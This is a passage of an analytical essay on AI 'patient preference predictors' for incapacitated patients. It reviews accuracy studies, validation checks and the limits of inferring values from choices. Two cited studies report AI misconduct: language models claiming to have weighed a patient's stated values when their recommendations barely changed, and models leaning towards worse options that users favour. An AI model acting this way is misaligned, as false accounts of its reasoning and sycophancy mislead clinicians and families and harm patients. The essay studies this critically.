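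*When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a Code & Cure podcast episode about the study, puts accuracy at about 58% for the partners, a little over 60% for the simple model and just over 70% for the personalised model. Much of the personalised model's lead of more than 12 points over the partners, who would actually make the decision, may come from how the researchers counted partners who didn't know.

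Meier and colleagues had used the same survey to study couples. On resuscitation, 27.3% of people were wrong about their partner's wish. People could also answer "I have no idea", which Meier and colleagues didn't count as correct. If about 58% were right and 27% were wrong, the remaining 15% or so had no idea. The two samples overlap but aren't identical, so the figures below are only approximate.

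| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Partners, counting "no idea" as a failure | 58% |
| Partners, counting "no idea" as a prediction of "yes" | 67% |
| Partners, leaving out "no idea" | 68% |
| Always predicting "yes" | 63% |
| Best model | 71% |

The second row assumes that people whose partners didn't know their preference wanted resuscitation as often as everyone else. The "always yes" figure comes from the 63.3% of Meier and colleagues' sample who wanted it. On these numbers, the best model was only about three percentage points more accurate than the partners who gave an answer, and seven or eight points more accurate than always answering yes. The simple model, at a little over 60%, may have been no more accurate than always answering yes.

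Still, a model always gives an answer, even when a partner has no idea what the patient would want. Code & Cure's hosts suggest that couples should talk first, and that a model might then be useful for whatever partners still don't know. That seems sensible, but to support it, researchers would have to report the model's accuracy for the patients whose partners had no idea. Those patients may be harder for a model to predict too.

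Personal data seem to have improved the predictions, though by at most about ten points, and demographic facts influenced the predictions most. These findings are compatible, because age might matter more than any single value while dozens of answers about values together still improve the prediction. But they give little support to the idea that the model had learned what was distinctive about each person.

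The personalised model also had an advantage that it would lack in a hospital. Participants rated how much they cared about being a burden or dying alone in the same paper questionnaire that asked about resuscitation, so a passing mood could have affected both sets of answers and made the model look more accurate. Meier and colleagues warn that some couples may have filled in the questionnaire together, which would have given partners an unfair advantage too.

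The mother's doctors would learn little even from a correct prediction in this study, because participants said whether they would want resuscitation in their current health, and 85% of Meier and colleagues' sample described their health as good or better. Their answers may also have depended on mistaken beliefs about how many people survive resuscitation. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) found that Swiss respondents who overestimated survival were more likely to want resuscitation.

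The survey's question about forgoing life-prolonging measures was closer to the mother's situation. Partners predicted the answer correctly 81% of the time. But about 95% of people would forgo these measures, so always predicting "forgo" would have been more accurate than the partners, and no model could have beaten that rule by more than about five points. Resuscitation was a better test of a model because people disagreed about it.

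### Twelve pairs and a language model

The Swiss models learned from tables of survey answers, so the study couldn't show whether a language model would do as well. Thiha and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a P4. In a study of 12 pairs of people, they trained a language model on a person's own answers to dilemmas and compared its predictions with a surrogate's.

| Predictor | Match rate |
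|---|---|
| Surrogates alone | 55.0% |
| Surrogates helped by the model | 61.7% |
| Language model alone | 81.7% |

These percentages would fit 33, 37 and 49 correct predictions out of 60, or five questions for each pair. If all 60 were independent, the margin of error on the model's score would be about ten points either way. But five answers from one person are likely to be related, so the true margin is probably wider. A single pair in which the model got everything right and the surrogate got everything wrong would account for more than eight of the 27 points between their scores.

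Luck alone is still unlikely to explain a gap this large. The study therefore supports the claim that a language model can learn something useful from a person's answers to dilemmas, but it can't show how much better than relatives such a model would be in general. The surrogates' 55% is also well below the usual two-thirds, so the questions may have been unusually hard or these surrogates unusually poor at answering them.

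The improvement from 55.0% to 61.7% is much weaker evidence, since it could come from just four answers. Even with the model's help, surrogates did much worse than the model, which is strange because they could have scored 81.7% by copying it every time. Suppose that whenever a surrogate disagreed with the model, she either kept her own answer or switched to the model's, and that she was equally likely to switch whether the model was right or wrong. To gain only four correct answers out of a possible 16, surrogates would have had to switch in about a quarter of their disagreements.

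The surrogates may have trusted their own knowledge of the person more than a computer's output, just as most of the Swiss partners felt they knew each other's wishes well. They may also have assumed the person shared their own wishes, and so found the model's answer implausible. Researchers could learn more by recording each surrogate's answer before and after she sees the prediction, and by telling some surrogates how accurate the model has been.

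Starke and Jox had predicted the opposite problem. They argued that surrogates could not realistically disregard a predictor that had proved more accurate than they were, so in practice the P4 would decide. An anonymous reviewer quoted by Earp and colleagues also worried that even an optional P4 might make families feel obliged to use it. The 12 surrogates apparently felt no such obligation, but nobody's life depended on their answers. A surrogate making a real decision in intensive care, with a doctor present, might find the model much harder to ignore.

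The model also had better evidence than the unaided surrogates, because it learned from the person's own answers to dilemmas while they had to rely on memory. A fairer test would show the surrogates the same answers and ask them to predict the rest. If the person answered the training and test questions in one sitting, the model could also have benefited from a passing mood that affected both sets of answers, as in the Swiss study. The mother has never answered a set of dilemmas, so a model for her would have to learn from whatever she left behind.

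How a language model uses such answers may matter as much as having them. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models prompts containing 20 examples of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, and asked them to predict that person's other decisions. The examples brought little or no consistent improvement. Yet a small neural network trained on the same 20 examples predicted 82% of the person's decisions, or 76% in a version of the task that allowed for indecision. The examples therefore contained useful information that the language models failed to use. If a P4 did badly in a test, researchers would need to check whether a simpler method could do better with the same data before concluding that the person was unpredictable.

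### Recommendations and later ratings

Other researchers have tested models on tasks that only resemble predicting a patient's choice. In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, Nolan, Balch and colleagues studied whether language models could take a patient's values into account when recommending treatment to surrogates and doctors. They used simulated patients, so they could not compare the recommendations with a real person's answers. Such a study can show whether a recommendation seems to fit a written description of someone's values, but it cannot test whether that description is accurate.

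*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes a stricter way to test whether recommendations respond to values. The researchers gave four language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, medical cases in 13 versions. One stated no preferences. Each of the other 12 added a sentence in which the patient took one side of one of six issues, such as whether "quality of life matters more than length of life". Each model recommended a treatment, rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5, and reported whether the patient's values had influenced the recommendation.

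This design lets researchers compare what a model reports with what it does. If the rating stays at 4 whether the patient wants to live as long as possible or dreads treatment, her values had no visible effect, even if the model reports that they did. But a rating that moves in the right direction might still move too far or too little for a particular patient. The patient in this design also tells the model what she values, which a P4 would have to work out.

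Balch, Chatham and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, suggest letting patients who can speak for themselves after treatment stand in for those who can't. They reviewed 68 studies in which machine learning predicted how patients would later rate outcomes such as their pain, mobility or satisfaction. They argue that if we knew how a patient would rate her life after an operation, we could know whether she would want it.

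The models were moderately good at this. Balch and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.78 for the best ones. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Unlike the Swiss study, these studies involved real treatment and checked the predictions against what patients said afterwards. But about two-thirds involved orthopaedic or spinal surgery, only one tested its model on an outside group of patients, and none examined whether the predictions changed anyone's care.

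The larger problem is inferring a choice from a rating of satisfaction. Only half of the happy locked-in patients in Bruno and colleagues' survey wanted resuscitation, so a model could predict the mother's later satisfaction perfectly and still be wrong about whether she would accept the ventilator.

When researchers checked which information best predicted patients' later ratings, the patients' own earlier ratings usually came first or second. Balch and colleagues take this as a reason to include patients' values in a P4. It is a weaker reason than it looks, because asking a patient about her knee before and after an operation is close to asking the same question twice, while most unconscious patients will never have answered a question about ventilators.

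### Unnecessary or unhelpful

Marchegiani argues that a P4 would be of no use even if it sometimes predicted correctly. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A P4 is supposed to be accurate, and to base its predictions on the patient's own expressed values rather than on what similar people want.
2. If her messages contain statements that bear on the decision, her family and doctors can read those statements. They can also see when she made them, to whom, and whether she was joking, all of which the model loses in training.
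3. If her messages contain no such statements, the model falls back on patterns in the general text it learned from. It then does the same job as a P3, but its answer looks personal and may even sound like her.
4. So a P4 is unnecessary in the first case and unhelpful in the second.

Starke and Jox had raised the danger in step 3 two years earlier. Earp and colleagues reply that it is a technical problem, because developers can adjust how strongly a model reflects the patient's text rather than its original training. That adjustment may help when the text is informative, but it cannot help if the patient never wrote anything relevant.

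Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever, a search tool that would spare families from searching through years of messages themselves. It would find relevant statements and show them word for word, with dates and sources, sorted into those for and against treatment. If the mother had once emailed a cousin about her friend in the nursing home, the daughter could read her exact words and might learn whether she had minded the place, the feeding or the loss of speech.

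The retriever would be most useful when the evidence conflicts. Marchegiani describes Alice, whose church taught that withdrawing life support is a sin. Alice repeated this view for years, but shortly before her accident she told a close friend that she had begun to doubt it. She hid her doubts from her family. A model trained on all her messages would probably repeat the older view because it appears more often. A retriever would show both, and the family could work out which she had come to believe. It would also show them the doubts she had hidden from them, and Marchegiani accepts that privacy is a greater problem for a retriever than for a P4.

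Most of the evidence people leave behind is of some use but not good enough to read an answer from directly, and the dilemma leaves this possibility out. The mother may have written hundreds of messages about hating to be fussed over, nursing her husband and looking forward to her garden. None of them settles whether she would want a ventilator, but together they might make one answer more likely. Somebody has to decide how much each message counts, and a model that had learned from many other people how such remarks relate to treatment choices might do this better than the daughter.

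Marchegiani would leave that judgement to the family and doctors, but showing relatives the patient's own words may not be enough. In the trial by Ditto and colleagues, reading a directive the patient had just completed did not significantly improve surrogates' predictions. A retriever might do better, because its quotations would address the decision at hand, but it needs testing as much as the P4 does. Researchers could randomly assign surrogates to see the quotations, a model's prediction, both or neither, and compare all four groups' predictions with the patients' own answers.

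As its proponents describe it, a P4 is already closer to a retriever. Earp and colleagues imagine it explaining a prediction by citing an email in which a man named John said he would never want to live unable to communicate. A family could check that the email exists and judge how seriously to take it, but they could not easily check that it was the reason for the prediction. Marchegiani points out that there is no reliable way to trace a trained model's answer to a particular piece of the patient's data. A language model can also write a plausible justification for an answer it reached in some other way.

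### How accurate would be accurate enough

Both sides of this dispute rely on a misleading accuracy figure. Earp and colleagues write that a P4 with "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most surrogates. Marchegiani cites 84% as the share of preferences that simulated people got right, and argues that a P4 would probably do worse. The figure is the normalised accuracy of Park and colleagues' copies of survey respondents, which matched 69% of people's answers before normalisation. That is almost the same as the 68% for surrogates, but the comparison means little because the copies answered questions about social attitudes and the surrogates answered questions about medical treatment.

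Earp and colleagues also count the Swiss study as an early success for something like a P4, and expect a model trained on the individual to be more accurate still. But the Swiss models used the same questions for everyone and learned from other people how the answers are related. A P4 would have to infer a preference from whatever one person had written. The study shows that a P3 with more personal information can work moderately well, but not whether a language model could do the same with a person's old emails.

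In their original proposal, Earp and colleagues said a P4 would only need to be somewhat more accurate than surrogates. Several critics think a small improvement would not be enough. Ballantyne and Style point to the cost of protecting the data, training doctors and building each patient's model. Biller-Andorno and colleagues argue that a P4 must clearly outperform surrogates if doctors are to use it to question a surrogate's judgement or settle a family dispute.

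Earp and colleagues now agree that the case for a P4 would be strongest if it were much more accurate than surrogates. But they argue that a P4 that was only as accurate could still be quicker, use more recent information and relieve relatives of some of the burden. It could also help patients who have no surrogate. This last argument seems the best, because the alternative for these patients is a guess by strangers. But they also lack the person most likely to notice that the model is wrong. In Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide*, Emily Moin, an intensive care doctor in Pennsylvania, says it is imperative to involve a human surrogate, who may understand the patient's wishes better.

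Ferrario and colleagues also demand that a predictor be clinically relevant. After 18 years, no hospital uses one, which they regard as a failure of design. Their example is intensive care for brain injuries. The mother's doctors need to know whether she would accept two more weeks on the ventilator for a modest chance of walking with a frame, and they may need to ask again when the chance changes. A model that predicts whether healthy people want resuscitation doesn't address that decision, however accurate it is.

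Nobody in the Swiss study or among the 12 pairs had lost capacity. The Swiss sample probably also included too few of the people most likely to lose it, since *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life*, another analysis of the same survey, says that people in very poor health or in nursing homes may be under-represented. A model trained on this sample could be least accurate for those people, who are the most likely to need it.

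Other critics would rather spend the money on advance directives. Mertes compares the P4 to an elaborate machine for a job that a simple hammer could do. This objection is strongest against a P4 that needs people to answer dilemmas or sit through a long interview, because someone willing to do that could probably also fill in a directive. Earp and colleagues reply that too few people write directives despite decades of campaigning, and that a P4 could use material people have already produced.

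Ballantyne and Style suggest combining the two by having a P4 fill in a draft directive that the person could correct while she is still competent. Each correction would show where the model had been wrong about her, while the model could still be fixed. Researchers would have to ask for her answers before showing her the draft, though, because someone with no settled view on ventilators might accept whatever the model had written.

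## Checks that need no answer from the person

Researchers can test a model that predicts an unconscious mother's choices even though she can't correct a draft directive. They can try it on simulated people whose preferences they have set, see whether its predictions change only when they should, and look for contradictions between the model and other evidence about her. A model that fails these checks is probably unsafe to use, but passing is weaker evidence because a model of somebody else could pass too.

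### Simulated people with known preferences

Researchers can create simulated patients from a discrete choice experiment, a survey in which people choose repeatedly between options whose features vary. A cancer patient might choose between a treatment that adds more months of life and one that costs less, then face dozens of similar pairs with different figures. Her choices show roughly how much weight she gives each feature. The test then works like this:

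1. Researchers fit a statistical model to real patients' choices.
2. They use it to give each simulated patient a set of weights.
3. They generate her choices from those weights, with some random variation.
4. They show a predictor some of her choices and ask it to predict the others.

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023, on 50 simulated cancer patients. Each simulated patient answered 48 questions about treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's answers, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

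Cheng and colleagues describe this 70.5% accuracy as comparable to that of surrogates. The percentages are similar, but surrogates predict real people's answers without first seeing 28 similar ones. A better comparison would be with the highest accuracy any model could be expected to reach, which researchers can calculate exactly for simulated patients because they set the chance of each answer. If these patients picked their likelier option only 75% of the time, that maximum would be 75%, and 70.5% would be close to it.

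In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), the same group then simulated 605 kidney patients who differed more from one another. Each patient chose six times between two donor kidneys, which differed in how long they would work normally, how long they would work poorly, and how long the patient would wait. GPT-4 predicted one of each patient's choices from some of the others.

| Choices GPT-4 had seen | Accuracy | Average confidence GPT-4 reported (0–100) |
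|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% | 75.6 |
| 3 | 78.2% | about 79 |
| 5 | 80.0% | about 79 |

Giving GPT-4 four more of a patient's choices raised its accuracy by only 4.5 points, so much of that accuracy may have come from what almost any patient would want, such as a kidney that works for longer. Researchers could test this by giving GPT-4 another patient's choices and measuring how far its accuracy fell. Its confidence matched its accuracy well on average, but that would also be true if it had been as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

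Recovering preferences that researchers set shows that a method can work, but not that real people's preferences have the same form. The simulated kidney patients all decided by adding up weighted features. A real patient might refuse any kidney with a long wait, whatever its other features, or have no settled preference at all. Researchers can make the test harder by also simulating people like these. If a predictor gave a 90% chance of refusal for a simulated patient who answered by coin toss, the prediction would imply a preference that the patient didn't have, an error that only a simulation could show so clearly.

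*Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) uses simulation to test a method for reproducing a whole population's survey answers. Wang and colleagues built a population from known simulated respondents, hid these among many others, and checked whether the method could pick them out. The method succeeded when the pool of candidates was good enough. But they also show that different mixtures of respondents can sometimes produce the same answers, so a good fit doesn't prove that the method found the right respondents.

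Using language models to play the patients would make the test too easy, because a P4 could predict their answers much more easily than those of real patients. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave two models profiles of 14,000 real people from a European survey and asked them to answer 15 attitude questions as those people. As a share of the total variation in real people's answers, the variation explained by the profiles was 19% for the real people, 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini. Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't solve this, since the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation that the profiles left unexplained in real people's answers.

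### Changes that should not matter

If a doctor adds "please" to a question about the mother, the model's prediction shouldn't change. To test this, researchers word the same case in several ways, without changing any relevant detail, and count how often the prediction changes.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin thinks P4s would do badly on such tests. Sharadin's *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable* cites evidence that the politeness, punctuation and word choice of a prompt can substantially affect a language model's performance. A wording that works for one model may not work for another, and training a model on a patient's data can change which wordings work. Sharadin therefore doubts that anyone could validate a way of questioning a P4 for all the decisions it might be used for.

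A study of medical advice gives some support for this worry. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote medical cases to change the patient's gender or tone, then asked five language models and ten physicians whether the patient needed care. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the physicians themselves. When the patient's description became more emotional or colloquial, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by ten percentage points.

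A rewrite might have accidentally changed something medically relevant, so Gourabathina and colleagues separately examined the cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, while the physicians gained 0.8. Selecting these cases almost guaranteed that the physicians would look steady, so comparing the models with them is unfair. But the selection doesn't explain why the models changed their recommendations. All five models are well behind the best current ones, which may be steadier.

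The order of the options can also change a model's answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for half of a small language model's responses, then converted those responses back to the original scale. For simulated liberals, the average answer on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.48 in the original order and 0.26 in the reversed order. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites research in which correcting for order and labelling moved models' answers towards an even spread across the options. Some of the apparent opinions therefore seem to have come from a tendency to pick certain positions or labels.

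Researchers could test a random sample of wordings, much as they test a sample of people, and estimate how often the prediction changes. They don't need to test every wording, which Sharadin is right to say nobody could do. A hospital could also make every doctor use the same form. That would make the predictions more consistent, though the form might favour one answer.

Deciding what is irrelevant is also harder when predicting preferences than when judging whether someone needs a scan. The tone of the doctor's question shouldn't affect the prediction, but the tone of the mother's emails might show how strongly she felt about her friend's life in the nursing home. Researchers therefore shouldn't expect the same prediction after rewriting those emails.

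A model's answers can also be stable but wrong. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated citizens, played by OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, with real survey respondents. Shuffling the answer options barely changed the average gap between the two groups' answers, which was 31 percentage points in the original order and 33 points when shuffled. On a question about housing, 98.8% of the simulated citizens put the same option in their top two, compared with 33.7% of real people.

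### Changes that should matter

A predictor that always answered "refuse" would pass every rewording test, so researchers also need to change something relevant, such as the patient's stated values, and check that the prediction moves in the right direction.

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* did this for treatment recommendations. Four language models rated them from 1 (least aggressive) to 5 (most aggressive). The table shows each model's average rating when the patient stated no preference, and how far that average moved when she stated one. The shifts in points are calculated from the study's index.

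| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average shift | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 8 of 8 |

Whenever the patient stated any values, the models' responses included a claim to have taken them into account. But Gemini's rating moved in the expected direction for only five of the eight statements that should have changed it. A model's claim to have considered someone's values is therefore poor evidence that it has. Telling GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before making a recommendation didn't make it more responsive to them.

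The paper describes these shifts as 3–7% of the largest possible shift, but half a point to 1.1 points out of four is 13–27%. Even that may understate how responsive the models were. The average includes four statements that weren't supposed to affect how aggressive treatment should be, such as wanting to hear all the options. Claude and Gemini also started at 2, so they could fall by only one point when a patient wanted less treatment. Statements about risk moved the ratings by about 1.2 points, compared with less than 0.4 for statements about how much say the patient wanted, which is roughly the right pattern.

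Nobody knows how far the ratings should have moved, though. Some treatments are so clearly beneficial that a patient's general preference for caution should hardly affect the recommendation. The study also used only two medical cases and ran each version once, so the differences it found between models could easily change with other cases.

The patients in this test stated their values outright, but a P4 would have to infer them from years of messages. Researchers could bring the test closer to that task by changing the messages, for example by removing all those about illness.

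### When different methods agree

Researchers can also measure the same preference in several ways. They might interview someone, ask her to rate how bad different conditions would be, give her a series of choices, and ask her relatives what she wants. If the methods have different weaknesses, agreement between them is evidence that each has measured something real.

Ratings and treatment choices tend to agree. *Measuring Preferences for Health States Worse than Death* (Patrick, Starks and colleagues, 1994) adapted existing methods to measure how people valued conditions close to or worse than death. *Preferences for Care at the End of Life*, a 2003 review by the US government agency AHRQ, reported that patients were less likely to accept life-sustaining treatment in conditions they considered worse than death. If the mother had rated permanent coma as worse than death and separately refused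 a ventilator for that state, each answer would support the other. But both could rest on the same mistaken idea of what a coma is like.

Agreement between methods proves less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose two methods each predict a yes-or-no answer correctly 70% of the time. In the second row below, half of the time both methods' answers come from the same source, such as a mistaken story about the patient, and otherwise their answers are independent.

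| How the two methods are related | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 58% | 84% |
| Same source in half of cases | 79% | 75% |
| Same source in every case | 100% | 70% |

Suppose two independent methods are each right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers. Both will be right 49% of the time (70% × 70%) and both wrong 9% of the time (30% × 30%), so out of 100 cases they will agree in 58 and be right in 49 of those. The more errors the methods share, the more often they agree, but the weaker the evidence their agreement provides that they are right. If a researcher reports only that two methods agreed 100% of the time, the two might in effect be the same method.

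Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when they tend to err in opposite directions. In the AHRQ review, Kass-Bartelmes and Hughes report that doctors tended to predict too little treatment and family members too much. If the mother's doctor and daughter both predicted that she would want the ventilator, the doctor's prediction would be especially informative, because doctors usually err the other way. Two sisters might agree simply because both would want treatment themselves.

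Two language models may also share errors. In the European survey, Gemini's answers had a correlation of 0.28 with the actual person's answers and 0.59 with the estimated average answer of people with the same profile. For GPT-5-mini, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.55. If both models predicted that the mother would refuse a ventilator, they might only be agreeing about what a typical widow of 71 would want.

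A model may also agree with a relative because the relative's own words suggested the answer. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) studied whether models shift towards worse options when users favour them. In 112 cases about the care of older people, most models showed no clear difference in this tendency between requests from patients and caregivers. So if the daughter's question said that her mother would surely want to keep fighting, the model's answer might reflect the daughter's view. Researchers should record her prediction separately and keep it out of the model's input.

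### Predictions that contradict each other

Suppose a model predicts that the mother would refuse a ventilator if she would recover with a weak arm, but accept one if she would recover with a weak arm and constant pain. These predictions are incoherent because the second outcome is the same as the first with pain added. Researchers can test for this by writing many pairs in which one outcome adds a harm to the other, and looking for cases where the model predicts she would accept treatment only for the worse outcome.

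As a group, people usually refuse more treatments when the imagined prognosis is worse. In *Advance directives for medical care* (1991), outpatients refused 79% of treatments when they imagined having dementia, and 87% when they imagined also having a terminal illness. They refused 57% when they imagined being in a coma with a chance of recovery, and 85% when they imagined being in a persistent vegetative state. A predictor could reproduce all four averages and still make inconsistent predictions about many individuals, so researchers need to check the predictions for each person separately.

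Individual people contradict themselves. Many discrete choice experiments include a question in which one option is at least as good as the other in every respect and better in at least one. In the studies reviewed in *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health*, the share of people who chose the worse option ranged from 0% to 21%. Another common test repeats a question. *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data* compared several coherence tests across many studies and found that people failed this one most often. But *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* notes that answering differently the second time doesn't violate the standard theory behind these surveys, because that theory treats choices as partly random.

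An apparent contradiction can also have a good explanation. In *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?*, MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues asked people who failed such tests about their choices. Of 201 respondents, 34 failed at least one test, and about 40% of those 34 gave reasons other than inattention or a mental shortcut. MacDonald and colleagues concluded that researchers should look into such answers before treating them as errors.

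A model might predict that the mother would refuse treatment that would leave her severely disabled and aware of it, but accept treatment that would leave her even more disabled and unaware. These predictions can be consistent if she thinks awareness would make the disability unbearable, because the second condition then isn't strictly worse for her. If nobody can find such an explanation, the model probably hasn't identified a stable preference.

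A model can easily be coherent without using any information about the person. The 1% rule that Shalowitz and colleagues proposed is always consistent. So is a model that always predicts what the mother's neighbour would want, if the neighbour's views are consistent.

### Learning the survey instead of the preference

One experiment shows how a predictor could score well by learning a quirk of the questions. Healthcare Economist's *Respondent selection of dominated choices in discrete choice experiments* (2026) describes a study by Genie and colleagues, who offered people a medical device with no benefits and some risks, and 54% chose it over no device. The researchers then told 170 people that the device offered no improvement and carried a risk of death or complications, and 71% of them still chose a device.

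Some people may have assumed that nobody would offer a useless device, and so imagined benefits that the survey didn't mention. Others may have disliked the idea of doing nothing. In either case, people seem to have responded to the words "device" and "no device" as well as to the listed risks and benefits. Attempts to help people understand a survey can also affect the result. *Guidance or Misdirection?* cites evidence that practice questions can anchor people on the first figures they see, which changes how much they appear willing to pay.

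A model trained on such answers could learn that people usually choose whatever the survey calls a device. It would then predict other answers to the same survey well, because those respondents tended to choose the same way. But if it predicted that the mother would want a ventilator because a ventilator is a device, it would be basing a prediction about her life support on how people answer surveys.

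To check whether the model has learned a quirk of the survey, researchers could relabel the options "A" and "B", or ask about the same decision in an interview. Holding back some of the survey's questions wouldn't reveal the problem, since the quirk affects those too. If the model's accuracy fell sharply in the new format, it had probably learned something about the survey. People's own answers might also change with the format, so researchers would need to question them again rather than score the model against their old answers.

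### Testing a prediction about the stroke patient

Suppose a P4 trained on the mother's messages gives an 80% chance that she would refuse to stay on the ventilator, compared with 70% for similar women. Researchers run five checks and get these invented results:

| Check | What the researchers do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | Give the P4 messages written to fit 200 simulated patients with known preferences | 78% correct when the messages discuss dependence, 52% when they don't |
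| Changes that should not matter | Reword the doctor's question 20 times and swap "continue" with "stop" | Chance of refusal stays between 77% and 83% |
| Changes that should matter | Replace the expected disability with a near-full recovery | Chance of refusal falls to 25% |
| Agreement | Record the daughter's prediction before she sees the model's | Both predict refusal |
| Coherence | Make the expected disability worse in three steps | Chance of refusal rises from 55% to 80% to 93% |

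These results look good, but in the simulation the P4 is little better than a coin toss when a patient's messages don't discuss dependence. The researchers therefore search the mother's messages and find only one that discusses it, an email from her daughter that mentions the remark her mother made in the car about the nursing home.

When they remove that email and run the P4 again, the predicted chance of refusal falls to 70%, the same as for similar women. The P4's prediction for this woman therefore differed from the prediction for similar women only because of her daughter's account of one remark, so its agreement with the daughter adds no independent support. If wrongly stopping treatment is three times as bad as wrongly continuing it, the doctors should stop at 80% but not at 70%. Whether they should remove the ventilator now depends on how far they trust the daughter's memory of that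 drive and her understanding of what her mother meant.

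## Why predicting choices does not establish what someone values

Even if the daughter remembered the drive perfectly, she could misunderstand why her mother would hate to live in a nursing home. Her mother may have valued her independence above almost everything else, or she may have cared most about being happy and wrongly assumed that nobody in a nursing home is. AI systems that learn what people want have the same problem, even though the people they learn from can still answer questions.

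Developers train many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is an attempt to learn a reward function, which represents what people want in numerical form.

Developers usually want to know more than which answer someone picked. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) defines the target as the judgement a person would make after weighing all the relevant information. Someone who compares two long medical answers in a minute can report which she prefers, but not which she would prefer if she had checked every claim. The system may also have to act in situations that nobody has faced, and in both cases no one can confirm the right answer.

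### Many values fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants. Their reasoning has six steps:

1. A person's behaviour results from her reward function and her "planner", which is whatever turns her wants into actions, including her biases and mistakes.
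2. Suppose an observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so watching her for longer would add nothing.
3. For any reward function at all, there is some planner that would turn it into exactly this behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the same actions.
4. Her behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.
5. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some of the simplest are absurd. She might want nothing and act by reflex, or want only to do whatever she does.
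6. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about as simple, in which she wants the reverse of everything and is systematically bad at getting it.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Their result depends on using a reasonable programming language, and they only conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones. But the sixth step is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their opposites.

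They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. We can't get these assumptions from observation alone, but people make them constantly. The daughter makes one when she assumes that her mother disliked the things she complained about.

### A patient who refuses surgery

Suppose a competent patient refuses an operation that would add 36 months to her life but cause two months of severe pain. She may be willing to give up 20 months of life to avoid a month of such pain. Or she may be willing to give up only four, but mistakenly expect the pain to last ten months.

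On either explanation, we can score an operation as the months of life it adds minus an amount for the pain she expects. She accepts if the score is positive.

| Decision | She values comfort | She values long life but overestimates pain |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier operation: 12 months gained, half a month of pain | 12 − 20 × 0.5 = 2, accept | 12 − 4 × 2.5 = 2, accept |
| This operation, as she imagines it | 36 − 20 × 2 = −4, refuse | 36 − 4 × 10 = −4, refuse |
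| This operation, once she is correctly informed | 36 − 20 × 2 = −4, refuse | 36 − 4 × 2 = 28, accept |

Both explanations would predict her past choices equally well, including any the researcher held back for testing. A thousand more choices of the same kind wouldn't help. A system could therefore predict all of them and still be wrong about what she values. To find out which explanation is right, the researcher has to test a situation where they predict different choices, for example by telling her how long the pain will really last.

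If she still refuses, she may value comfort, or she may not believe the doctor, so the researcher should also ask how long she now expects the pain to last.

This test doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because their imaginary observer already knows what the person would do when correctly informed. The test works only if we assume that well-informed people tend to choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point with a poker player, Alice, who may be trying to win money or to flatter her opponent by letting him win. The same bet could fit either aim. We could learn more by watching her play when she knows his cards, but only because we already assume a great deal about how people pursue their aims.

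*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for idealised users who learn by trial and error. Suppose an option succeeds 80% of the time, but a biased user notices only half of its successes. She will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 40% of the time. An observer who sees only the two users' choices can do no better than guess which one is biased, however long the observation lasts.

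Intervening can help an observer detect some biases. To test whether a user has confirmation bias and discounts bad news about an option she already favours, the observer can make that option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user will give up on it, while a biased one will probably carry on. But this wouldn't expose the user who misses half of the successes, because she notices failures as well as anyone. The test has to target the difference between the explanations. Tests on patients also have to be ethical, so a doctor could correct a patient's beliefs but could not make her treatment fail.

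### What data can settle

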